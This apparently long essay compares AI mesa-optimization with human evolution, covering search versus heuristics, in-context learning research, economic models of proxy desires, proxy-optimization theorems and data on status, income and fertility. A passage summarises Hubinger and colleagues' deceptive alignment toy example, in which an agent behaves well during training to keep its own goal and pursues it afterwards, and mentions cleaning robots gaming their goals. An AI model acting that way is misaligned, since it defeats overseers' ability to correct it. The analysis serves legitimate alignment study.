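Hubinger and colleagues apply the model to evolution. The natural world is so varied that natural selection can do only a little tuning for each situation, and the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, stay simple. Animals with nervous systems, especially humans, can instead work out what to do in the situation they face.

But plants live in the same varied world, so diversity alone can't explain why they don't search. The likely explanation is that a search uses resources to run once it exists, which the formula leaves out. A brain uses energy all the time, and an organism that can't move has few actions to choose between.

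The design of the human brain also had to be encoded in DNA, which is much too short to specify each connection separately. Natural selection can't adjust those connections one at a time. It can only favor some DNA sequences over others. This favors a compact brain design, which may have favored general procedures, including search. Gradient descent sets each parameter of a network directly, so it doesn't have this constraint. Vendrov accepts the compression argument for evolution but rejects it for current neural networks. If he is right, the fact that selection produced human planners is weaker evidence that gradient descent will do the same.

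It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual search. In the discussion of his post, Vendrov credits language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. Someone who bakes bread from a recipe benefits from a great deal of trial and error without doing any.

### Could rules of thumb be enough?

Hubinger and colleagues took the best chess and Go programs of the time as a sign that some tasks need search while the system is running. Those programs combined learned rules of thumb with a tree search that programmers had built in. One commenter pointed out that AlphaZero, the leading example, could search well because it had the exact rules of the game. A system that has to guess the results of its actions may search badly. The systems that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft didn't use AlphaZero's approach, and the commenter expected that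 a large enough collection of rules of thumb could reach any level of performance.

Another commenter replied with an invented game. Two players take turns adding a letter, A or B, to a string. After each turn, a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that changes completely if a single letter changes. After ten turns, the first player wins if the code's first bit is 1. Similar positions have unrelated outcomes, so no rule of thumb can predict the winner, but a program can check all 1,024 continuations. The first commenter then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define the term. This limit seems fair, since few real tasks are scrambled like this one, but it leaves open how often models will be trained on tasks where only search works.

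### Later theory and experiments

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) analyzes a related choice, between hard-coding a behavior and letting an agent learn it during its lifetime. The agent has two levers and a fixed number of pulls. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payoff that stays fixed during the agent's life but varies between lives, following a bell curve centered on −1. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, the uncertain lever is better in only about 2% of lives, and the agent should ignore it. If the standard deviation is 10, that lever is better in about 46% of lives and may be worth trying.

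Diversity favors flexibility here too, but only if the agent has time to use what it learns. When payoffs vary a lot from pull to pull, a short-lived agent should stick with the safe lever, even though the other might be much better. The boundary between the two strategies is sharp. When Lange and Sprekeler trained neural networks on the same task, each strategy appeared roughly on its predicted side of the boundary. They also trained 1,000 networks just inside the region where learning was optimal. Some learned to explore, while others never touched the uncertain lever. This supports the worry about small steps, because networks with the same task and training method got stuck on different strategies.

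More recent work studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can often work out a new task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) tested this by having transformers infer numerical rules from examples. With up to about 64 different rules in training, the network behaved as if no other rules existed. With more, it came close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works on new rules. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derived a transition of this kind mathematically for a simplified transformer. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the transition persists when the training tasks share structure.

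Researchers disagree about what causes the transition from memorizing to generalizing. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains it much as the compression argument would. Memorizing fits the training data better, but it needs a more complex solution as the number of tasks grows, and eventually the complexity outweighs the better fit. Widening part of the network made memorizing more likely. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes the transition to learning speed instead. In the small transformer it studied, one part memorized while another generalized, and the outcome depended on which learned faster, not on a shortage of capacity.

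These results support the claim that diversity favors general methods over stored answers, but they don't show that the general method is search. A computer can do ridge regression by solving a set of equations directly, without comparing candidate answers. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) comes closer to showing search. It proves that under certain conditions a one-layer linear transformer learns to run an optimization algorithm on the data in its input. When a key condition fails, the network generally doesn't learn ordinary gradient descent. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes well beyond these findings when it cites compression, diversity and the need for planning as pressures that make mesa-optimization "likely in capable systems". Determining whether large trained networks do search requires experiments that examine their internal computations.

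## Why selected agents pursue proxies

Someone who wanted only to leave descendants would still eat, court partners and keep up friendships, because all of these help. So it isn't obvious why people have separate desires for food, sex and status when a single desire for descendants would seem to be enough. One reason is that selection acts on what organisms do, not on why they do it. The other is that an individual can learn little in one lifetime about what leads to descendants.

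### Different goals, same behavior

Hubinger and colleagues described training as two nested maximizations, and this description fits organisms too. Selection favors genes according to the behavior they lead to, while an organism does whatever best satisfies its wants. If two sets of wants lead to the same behavior, selection can't favor one over the other.

A record of successful behavior doesn't determine which goal produced it, a problem called unidentifiability. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button, and each press turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the agent scores points only for light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score. The delay reveals that the points come from the lamp, since they arrive ten seconds after each press.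 But an agent scores no better for caring about the lamp, so training doesn't eliminate the one that only wants to press the button.

Sex and children were similarly hard to separate before reliable contraception. A couple who wanted sex and a couple who wanted a baby would have done much the same thing, and both would probably have had a baby, so selection would hardly have favored one desire over the other. Selection could still favor a separate desire to look after babies, because the couples' behavior could have differed after the birth.

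Many goals fit any training record, and only one of them is the base objective, so Hubinger and colleagues infer that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each goal that fits. If training were much more likely to produce the base objective, the number of alternatives wouldn't matter much. But there are reasons to think it is more likely to produce proxies.

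### The cost of wanting descendants

Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxies save computation. They give the example of a child who feels no pain and cares only about having descendants. To see why she shouldn't stub her toe, she would have to realize that an injured toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later. An ordinary child avoids stubbing her toe because it hurts. Selection has already favored children who dislike injuries, so she can use her intelligence to avoid them without first working out why she should.

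Pursuing a proxy only helps if its link to the base objective is fairly stable, but the link doesn't have to be perfect. An organism that plans well for food may leave more descendants than one that uses up its time calculating whether food will help it reproduce. Using a proxy reduces computation most in complicated environments, where consequences are hardest to trace. This creates a dilemma for AI developers. Penalizing a network for computation may make it less likely to plan at all, but if it does plan, the same penalty favors a goal that takes less computation to pursue over the right one.

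Inclusive fitness is also a hard concept to acquire. Early humans could see and taste food, but they could not learn from experience that DNA existed or how their actions affected its spread. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a desire to spread one's genes would have required an innate model of DNA and of the many things that influence fitness. Specifying such a model would take a lot of genetic information, whereas a liking for sweetness need only refer to a signal from the tongue. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

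The essay also explains proxies by the order in which abilities evolved. Animals had rewards for eating and mating for millions of years before any could plan far ahead. When human ancestors began to plan, planning for those rewards took a much smaller change than replacing them with a single new goal. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about gradient descent. Applied to animals, their point is that a desire for sugar helps as soon as an animal can find fruit, but a desire for descendants doesn't help until the animal can also predict which actions lead to them. A process that works by small improvements will therefore tend to produce the proxy first, and may or may not correct the goal later.

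These arguments best explain why evolution didn't give humans a desire to spread their genes. They are weaker at explaining why it wouldn't give them a desire for children, because early humans could see and count their children. Many people do want children and love them, but this doesn't explain why people don't treat everything else as a means to having them.

### Learning from too few children

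Economists have approached this question by asking which desires would lead to the most offspring. They treat it as a principal-agent problem, like that of a firm's owner (the principal) who must motivate a manager (the agent) who knows more about the daily business. Here the principal is nature, which is shorthand for selection among inherited desires, and the agent is the individual. Instead of paying the agent, nature determines what the agent wants. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits Kenneth Binmore with introducing this metaphor.

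Evolution could also fix the agent's actions directly, but the list of instructions would be long. To choose correctly between any two of 100 foods, an animal would need 4,950 instructions, one for each possible pair. If it instead has a liking of the right strength for each food, 100 settings are enough.

In Robson's model, an individual chooses repeatedly between two sources of food without knowing how much each provides. If she judges them by how many children she has, she gets only a few observations and may well choose wrongly. Judging them by how much she eats soon gives her plenty of evidence, and a simple rule then gives her the highest expected number of offspring. Animals seem to learn efficiently from quick rewards. In an experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success and came within 5% of the highest payoff theoretically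 possible.

Robson and Robalino (2025) give a numerical example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A leads to two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓, while option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tied. The chance that A gives two and B gives one is 4/9, and the chance of a tie followed by a coin toss that picks A is 2/9. She therefore commits to A two-thirds of the time and to B, the worse option, one-third of the time. Excluding the trials, she can expect about 1.56 offspring, while an individual with an innate preference for A can expect about 1.67.

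Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Suppose people on one diet have 2.0 children on average and people on another have 2.2, and that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. An observer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, needs this many complete lifetimes from each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (2.0 + 2.2)}{(2.2 - 2.0)^2} \approx 820$$

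Nobody in an ancestral band could have collected so many records. But in a large population, a heritable taste for the better diet would double relative to its rival in a little over seven generations, because a 10% advantage per generation compounds to nearly a factor of 2 after seven. Larger effects can be detected with fewer records. If one diet halved the average number of offspring from 2.0 to 1.0, about 24 lifetimes from each group would be enough. The small-sample argument is therefore strong for choices with modest effects but weak for obvious dangers such as starvation.

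### Knowing that food is good and knowing where it is

Even if an individual couldn't learn the value of food from her own children, she might know it innately. She could then want only children and eat for their sake. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, accept that this would work perfectly but dismiss it as unrealistic, because humans lack most of the innate knowledge it would require. In their model, evolution has built up information that food is good, since food aided survival throughout evolutionary history, while the individual knows where food is today. Evolution can pass its information on to her only as desires, not as facts, and she acts on those desires using what she knows.

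Suppose a woman has to decide how many hours to spend gathering food. Her ancestors' experience suggests six hours, but food looks plentiful today, so her own evidence suggests two. If the ancestral experience is three times as precise as her evidence, the best estimate is the weighted average ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2 = 5 hours. If her only goal were to have children, she would gather for two hours, because she doesn't know her ancestors' experience.

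Nature can correct this by changing her utility, the quantity she tries to maximize. In the simplest example that Rayo and Robson give, offspring decrease with the square of the distance between what she does and what would have been ideal. The right utility is then

$$U = \text{offspring} - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(x - s)^2$$

where *x* is the number of hours she chooses, *s* is the number that ancestral experience favors, and λ is the weight on that experience. With λ = ¾ and *s* = 6, the extra term is 3(*x* − 6)², and she expects the most utility from five hours. She still believes that two hours would give her the most children. By her own estimate she is giving up children for food, yet on average she has more children than if she had followed that estimate.

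The extra term should be largest where ancestral experience is much more reliable than the individual's own evidence. Rayo and Robson use this to explain why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a polar bear but often have good reasons to cross a river, so their own judgment matters more with rivers. This is only an anecdote. Smell may be a better example, since people appear to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems without knowing that compatibility affects their children's fitness.

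### Desires that make up for mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study an agent who misreads her evidence. She has to accept or reject an option, such as eating some food that is risky to get. If she accepts, she survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if she rejects it, with probability *q*. She gets a signal about each probability and turns the signals into estimates. Surviving to reproduce gives her a utility of 1, and the act of eating gives her a further utility *y*, whatever happens afterwards. She therefore eats if

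$$y + \text{estimate of } p - \text{estimate of } q > 0$$

The crucial assumption is that the agent must use the same rule to interpret every signal, even though some signals are more reliable than others. Selection can adjust *y* and even find the best single rule, but it can't give her a different rule for each situation. If it could, she would do best by wanting only to survive and reproduce.

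Let Δ be the true difference *p* − *q*, and δ her estimate of it. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best *y* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta \mid \delta = -y) = 0$$

The pleasure of eating should make an agent undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good. She needs no pleasure if she already judges those cases correctly. If eating is actually better when she thinks the options are equal, selection favors some pleasure in eating.

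In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she knows it exactly. *q* is always ⅓, but her signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which she takes at face value. The true advantage of eating then averages 1/6 + δ/2, so the best *y* is ⅓. She survives to reproduce 50% of the time with no pleasure in eating, about 52.5% with *y* = ⅓, and 55.6% with perfect choices. So the pleasure makes up for part of her ignorance, though it also sometimes leads her to eat when she shouldn't.

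The best strength for a desire thus depends on what people misjudge, not on how valuable the action is. If people like sex and know that courtship leads to it, they don't also need to enjoy courtship. The best strength can also vary with the setting. People find cashews harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people can judge fairly well whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but not whether they can safely skip the food in front of them, since famine may follow years of plenty. Selection could then favor discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten, which would encourage eating without encouraging reckless hunts.

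Samuelson and Swinkels admit that the assumption of a single rule is literally false. It stands in for the more plausible claim that people face far more situations than they could have innate rules for. Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why selection can adjust a desire more easily than a belief. If people who like carrots slightly more leave more offspring, the stronger liking can spread, but innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would require many coordinated changes to the brain.

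In both models, the best-designed agent still cares somewhat about offspring or about surviving to reproduce. The models explain why people want food as well as children, but not why anyone would be indifferent to children. They also concern desires that increased the number of offspring in the conditions where those desires evolved, so liking food for its own sake isn't a defect. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the same desires may no longer be the best ones in modern conditions, especially given contraception.

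### Why a proxy keeps working, or stops

Whether a desire still serves the base objective in new conditions depends on what connected the two in the old ones. Hubinger and colleagues represent these connections with causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that more of A leads to more of B.

Suppose a man wants status, and high-status men in his society attract more partners and so have more children. (The strength of this link in real populations would have to be measured.) He is side-effect aligned, because pursuing status also increases the base objective, reproduction. If he instead gains status in a celibate priesthood, this side effect disappears.

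A couple who have several children so that they will be supported in old age are instrumentally aligned, because they pursue the base objective, reproduction, as a means to their own goal. A state pension that provided the same support would remove this reason to have children. In the general case, some activity contributes to both the agent's own goal and the base objective, as when hunting well brings a man status and also feeds his children.

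| Type of proxy alignment | Causal graph | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | status → children | status from a celibate career |
| Instrumental | children → support in old age | a state pension |
| General | status ← hunting → well-fed children | status from something other than hunting |

Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots as examples. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors may scatter the dust so that it can sweep again, and one whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner may dump the soil out of a potted plant.

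A mesa-optimizer can also be pseudo-aligned without pursuing a proxy. In approximate alignment, its goal is an inaccurate copy of the base objective because it can't represent that objective exactly. An example would be a person who wanted to help relatives in proportion to relatedness but could judge relatedness only roughly. In suboptimality alignment, the goal is wrong but the agent's mistakes make it behave well. For example, a couple who want no children might rely on a useless charm to prevent pregnancy. They would have children only because they were mistaken, and better information would make them less aligned with natural selection.

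Deceptive alignment is a form of instrumental alignment in which a system behaves well to avoid being changed. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, the base objective is for an agent to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B. It has two training runs, then three runs in which nothing can alter its goal. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times. To choose this strategy, the agent has to know about its training, care about later runs and expect the threat of modification to end. Ancestral humans couldn't have done this because they didn't know about natural selection. Having few children doesn't alter a person's own desires either.

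### When pursuing a proxy harder makes things worse

A proxy can also fail without any change in conditions, if an agent pursues it too hard at the expense of other things that matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has several valuable features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some of them.

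The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, where the true objective is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources allow only states where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. To apply this to people, let *x* be a woman's status and *y* the care she gives her children, and suppose that her reproductive success depends on the sum. She starts with 3 of each but wants only status. One path she might take is this:

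| Status (*x*) | Care (*y*) | True objective (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, a mother seeking status has resources to spare, so she can gain status without reducing care for her children, and the true objective rises. After that, she has to take resources from her children, and each further unit of care she gives up gains her less status than the last.

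Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent's pursuit of a proxy leads to a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could reduce one of those features further and use the resources to increase one the proxy includes. This alone doesn't show that the outcome is worse than the starting point, since the gains might outweigh the losses.

To get that result, they add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of the true objective, the set of states that reach it within the available resources, ignoring the features' minimum values, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without running out of resources or falling below that level. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad, provided some feature outside the proxy can fall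 far enough. In the example, status can never exceed about 4.32, so if care could fall to −100, the total would fall to about −96.

Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because features may have minimum values that limit the damage. If the woman starts with 2 of each, pursuing status alone raises her total from 4 to 4.25, even though Compactness holds. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it can't hold for any objective that has a minimum. The number of children a person has can't go below zero, so the theorem about unlimited losses doesn't apply to it. Yet someone could have fewer surviving children by caring only about status.

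Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature outside the proxy is currently above its minimum and every available state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Pursuing the proxy far enough then leaves things worse than they were at the start. The woman who starts with 3 of each meets this condition, because her total can't exceed 4.25 without any care, but the woman who starts with 2 of each doesn't. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best available states have more than the minimum of some feature outside the proxy. If it holds, pursuing the proxy to the end misses the best outcome but may still improve on the starting state.

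Actual Balance is easier to believe than Compactness, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. If you already know that a complete lack of care would be worse than the present, you already know that giving up all care makes things worse. The argument depends mostly on the theorem that the agent will give up all care, which concerns only the end of the process. Neth acknowledges that the theorem doesn't predict how soon the harm begins.

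The theorem also relies on the agent's ability to trade each feature against the others. Until contraception became available, couples couldn't easily have plenty of sex and no children, so a stronger desire for sex wouldn't have driven the number of children to its minimum.

People also have many desires at once, and most parents who want status care about their children too. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) treat each human goal as a different proxy for fitness. They argue that these goals track fitness better in balance than when a person pursues one to excess, as in addiction. They do not measure fitness in this short commentary, but their claim fits the model, because when a person's desires include more features, fewer are left to fall to their minimum.

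Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, a designer who regularly updates the proxy can guide an agent to the best available state. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure the features that were too hard to measure in the first place. Natural selection can change people's desires without such measurements, but it takes many generations, and reliable contraception became common within two or three.

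## Status, wealth and number of children in human populations

A desire for status could have worked as a proxy for reproduction only if people with more status tended to leave more descendants. Researchers test this by comparing people's status or wealth with the number of children they have had, ideally by the end of their childbearing years. Some count only children who survived to a certain age. Inclusive fitness is much harder to measure, because researchers would have to estimate how many extra children each person's relatives had thanks to that person's help. If the usual account of the human example is right, people with more status should have more children in societies without modern contraception, and this link should weaken once contraception and other modern conditions arrive.

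### Societies without industry

In 1979 the anthropologist William Irons reported that among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran, wealthier men had more children than poorer men of the same age. He suggested that societies define success differently, but that in most of them it consists of things that make reproduction more likely. In *Pastoralism and Wealth Inequality* (2010), Borgerhoff Mulder, Fazzio and colleagues describe how men with large herds can marry several wives and have many healthy children, whose labor then makes the herds more productive. A correlation between herders' wealth and their number of children therefore reflects causation in both directions.

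*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies, which measured men's status by their strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was positive but modest, at 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). If both quantities follow bell curves, about 56 of every 100 men in the higher-status half of a society would also be in the half with more reproductive success, compared with 50 if status made no difference.

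The strength of the link depended on what the studies counted and on whether men could have several wives. In this table, positive numbers mean that status helped:

| Measure of reproductive success | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (such as number of wives or age at marriage) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
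| Children's survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Qualities of the wife (such as her age or productivity) | 0.00 | 0.15 |

High-status men therefore seem to have had more surviving children mainly because they fathered more, and only slightly because more of those children survived. Marriage can contribute to this even when men don't have extra wives. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, respected men marry women who start having children earlier, and *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* suggests that this is how status most increases men's reproductive success.

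Von Rueden and Jaeggi also found a much stronger link between dominance rank and mating success in males of other primate species. Their abstract gives the correlation as 0.80, but their results give 0.80 as a Fisher's Z, a transformed correlation that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. That is still much stronger than the link in humans. A desire for status would have been a weaker proxy for reproduction in humans than in a typical monkey troop, though still better than none.

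The forager results matter most here because most of human evolution took place among foragers. The figure was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grow food in garden plots, 0.18 for farmers who use plows or draft animals, and 0.29 for herders. The herder figure rests on only 15 results, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Status therefore seems to bring foraging men about as much reproductive benefit as it brings farming men, even though many foraging groups are fairly equal and farming made it possible to accumulate land and animals. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* likewise found that, across 90 human populations, reproductive inequality hardly varied with how people got their food.

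Living foragers are an imperfect guide to the Pleistocene, however. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that they may be unusually egalitarian because farmers and states have pushed them onto poor land. If so, status may have mattered more in the past than it does among them now. Some of the foragers and gardeners in the sample are monogamous partly because of contact with Christianity, which would also weaken the link between status and number of children. But health could make the link look stronger than it is, because a strong, healthy man may have more surviving children whether or not anyone admires him. The link also varies a great deal, even among similar societies. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors, who lived in much the same way, did not.

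Even a perfect measurement of this link in the past wouldn't show that selection favored a *desire* for status. Selection would have favored it only if the desire was also partly heritable and men with more of it gained more status as a result. Both conditions are plausible, but the 288 results don't test either.

### Vining's problem

Many researchers found that successful people in industrial societies had fewer children. *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), by the demographer Daniel Vining, called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behavior by natural selection. If people use favorable circumstances to spread their genes, the rich should have large families. Vining reviewed evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success or measured aptitude tended to have fewer children. The only exceptions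 he found were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility.

The evidence had weaknesses. Many censuses and surveys record only women's children, or only children living in the household, so they miss a divorced man's children who live with their mother. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, add that some studies, including Vining's, counted the children of people who had not finished having them. A lawyer who eventually has three children, the first at 34, would be recorded as childless at 30. Many studies also ranked people by the prestige of their occupations, which combines income with education, although the two can affect family size in opposite ways.

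In a 1993 study, Daniel Pérusse surveyed men in Quebec and, like many other researchers, found no correlation between their status and their number of children. He then estimated how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception, based on how often they had sex and with how many partners. This estimate rose steeply with status. If it's accurate, high-status men still had the advantage in mating that would once have given them more children, but contraception prevented this.

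The estimate depends on men's own reports of their sex lives, which they may exaggerate. It also ignores how behavior would change without contraception. For example, people might choose fewer partners if they risked a pregnancy each time. Researchers who study populations that use contraception still often measure mating success instead of number of children. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that this assumes mating success led to reproductive success under ancestral conditions. The figures of 0.13 to 0.20 for mating success in nonindustrial societies show that status brings men partners there, but not how many children those partners add.

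### Men's income and women's income

Better data have since shown a different pattern for men. In 2006, Rosemary Hopcroft analyzed income and education separately in a representative American sample. More educated people of both sexes had fewer children, but men with higher incomes had more. Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber found in 2007 that Swedish men with higher incomes also had more children, while women with higher incomes had fewer.

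Nettle and Pollet used a British study that set out to follow everyone born in one week of March 1958. The study still included 11,939 of the original 17,416 people at age 46, when nearly all of them had finished having children. Among those with the necessary data, the correlation between income and number of children was 0.10 for about 2,600 men and −0.18 for about 3,000 women. A doubling of income was associated with roughly 0.16 more children for men and roughly 0.24 fewer for women. Income accounted for only about 1% of the variation in men's number of children and 3% in women's.

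Nearly all of the effect for men came from childlessness. When Nettle and Pollet left out men without children, income no longer had a significant effect on family size. The study's figures imply that doubling the income of a man with a 20% chance of being childless, roughly the male average, would cut that chance to about 12%. For a woman with a 16% chance, roughly the female average, doubling her income would raise it to about 25%. Poor men were also much more likely never to have married. Nettle and Pollet suggest that women prefer partners with more money, which would leave some poor men without a partner.

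The study measured income at age 46, after most of these people's children were born, so income could be a result of family size. This explanation is more likely for women, many of whom give up work or work part-time to look after children. The analysis also leaves out anyone without earnings, including full-time mothers. A negative correlation for women therefore doesn't mean that a pay rise stops them from having children, or that women in poor households have more children, since a woman with a small income of her own may have a rich husband. Fathers may also work longer hours to support their children, though Nettle and Pollet think earlier research on income and marriage makes this an unlikely explanation for the correlation in men.

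Population registers avoid some of these problems. They cover everyone, so researchers don't lose participants or have to rely on men to report children from past relationships. *A matter of time* describes these advantages in Finnish data. Researchers can also use registers to add up earnings over a whole career instead of taking one year. Martin Kolk did this in 2023 for Swedes born between 1940 and 1970, using their total income from age 20 to 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. Women with higher incomes had fewer children in the earliest cohorts but more in the latest. Part of this change may come from state benefits for parents, which count as disposable income.

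| Population | Measure of income | Men with higher incomes | Women with higher incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2006) | personal income | more children | no comparable rise |
| Sweden (2007) | personal income | more children | fewer children |
| Britain, born 1958 (2008) | take-home pay at 46 | more children | fewer children |
| Sweden, born 1940–70 (2023) | total income from 20 to 60 | more children | fewer at first, later more |

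These results contradict Vining on men's income, but not on everything he called success. In the British data, men with degrees had about twice the odds of being childless as the least educated men with the same income. A man may therefore gain status through education and still have fewer children than a less educated man who earns as much. Whether status still works as a proxy for reproduction depends on the kind of status a person pursues.

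Nettle and Pollet also compared the link for men across societies, using correlations and similar measures. The average was 0.13 in three industrial countries, 0.24 in three historical farming populations of European descent, and 0.63 in two Kenyan societies where rich men marry several wives. The average for hunting skill in three foraging societies was 0.30. Some of this difference may be due to measurement, because income varies more from year to year than land or cattle do. Nettle and Pollet conclude that modern conditions have weakened the link for men without reversing it.

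They add that selection on men's income in industrial countries is about as strong as typical selection in other species. This seems slightly overstated, because biologists usually divide each individual's number of offspring by the average before calculating such figures, which would give about 0.07 instead of 0.10 for the British men. None of these figures measures genetic change, which would require income to be partly heritable.

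### Do small families pay off later?

A couple with two children could eventually have more descendants than a couple with four. If the smaller family spends twice as much on each child, those children may grow up richer, marry more easily and have larger families. Low fertility would then serve the base objective, and the number of children would be a misleading measure of reproductive success. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring.

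However, the required advantage is large. The couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as the couple with four only if the two children have, on average, twice as many children each as the four do. If the children from the large family average 1.8 each, those from the small family must average 3.6, which would be exceptional in any rich country today.

The trade-off does seem to have existed in poorer conditions. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless women, each additional birth added less to reproductive success than the one before, because women who had more children saw fewer of them survive to have families. Women in landowning families didn't face the same diminishing returns. So even before industrialization, the family size that left the most descendants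 depended on what parents could provide.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested the idea in 2012 by tracing several generations of descendants of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people who had few children did better at school, got more education and earned more. Descendants of well-off parents benefited most from small families. But the descendants did not have more children as a result, and people who had fewer children ended up with fewer descendants.

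This is good evidence against the idea that modern couples leave more descendants by having fewer children. It covers only Sweden, over about a century when the country was peaceful and had a growing welfare state. A richer family line might still do better in a famine or a war, but nobody can measure that benefit in people who experienced neither. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson also found that a person's number of children strongly predicted their number of later descendants, which makes counts of children a more trustworthy measure of fitness in societies like Sweden.

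### The fall in fertility

European women once had more than five children each on average. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes two later changes. The average fell below three in most of Europe between the late nineteenth century and about 1970. Women then began to postpone their first child, from typically before 25 to around 30 in countries such as Germany and Spain, and often had fewer than two children.

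Fertility has since fallen in most of the world. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the global rate was about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. South Korea's official rate for 2024 was 0.75. These are total fertility rates, the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates applied throughout her life. The rate can temporarily fall below the number of children women eventually have when they postpone births, but postponement can't account for a rate as low as South Korea's over many years.

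Contraception is a distributional shift from the environment in which humans evolved, much like the change from red doors to blue ones in the maze. Before contraception, a desire for sex led fairly reliably to children. Now a couple can have sex thousands of times and have two children or none. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of rival evolutionary explanations, calls this account "adaptive lag". In the review's summary of this view, natural selection never gave people a psychology for choosing the best family size, because they hadn't needed one.

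But modern contraception can't have started the decline in Europe. The contraceptive pill came into use in 1960, when birth rates had already been falling for decades. Before then, couples used withdrawal, abstinence and condoms, and some married late. Contraception also doesn't explain why people want to avoid having children. If couples had still wanted six children, better contraception would have helped them space the births but would not have cut the total to two.

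Other explanations concern why people wanted fewer children. One is that more children survived. A couple who wanted three adult children needed about five births when two in five children died, but only three once almost all survived. Such a drop in births would leave the number of surviving children unchanged, so it can't explain why families came to have fewer than two children on average.

A second explanation is that children became more expensive. On a farm, children could work from a young age, and relatives lived nearby to help look after them. In an economy with skilled, paid work, children need years of education and contribute almost nothing to their parents' income. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, safer conditions also encourage parents to spend more on each child, because the child is more likely to live long enough to benefit.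 No amount of spending on education is obviously enough, which may be why richer parents don't simply have more children and spend the same amount on each.

Competition for status can have the same effect. If what matters is how a child compares with others, every family has to spend more when its neighbors do. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also suggest that, in societies where inherited wealth strongly affects children's prospects, parents may have fewer children to avoid dividing the inheritance. The desire for status then leads people to have fewer children, even though status may bring a man more partners. People at the very top may be an exception, because they can afford many expensive children.

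Pensions removed another reason to have children, the need for support in old age. This explanation predicts that fertility will fall most among people who would otherwise have depended on their children, and least among the rich, who could always pay for care. But wealthy and educated people were often the first to have smaller families, which is hard to explain this way.

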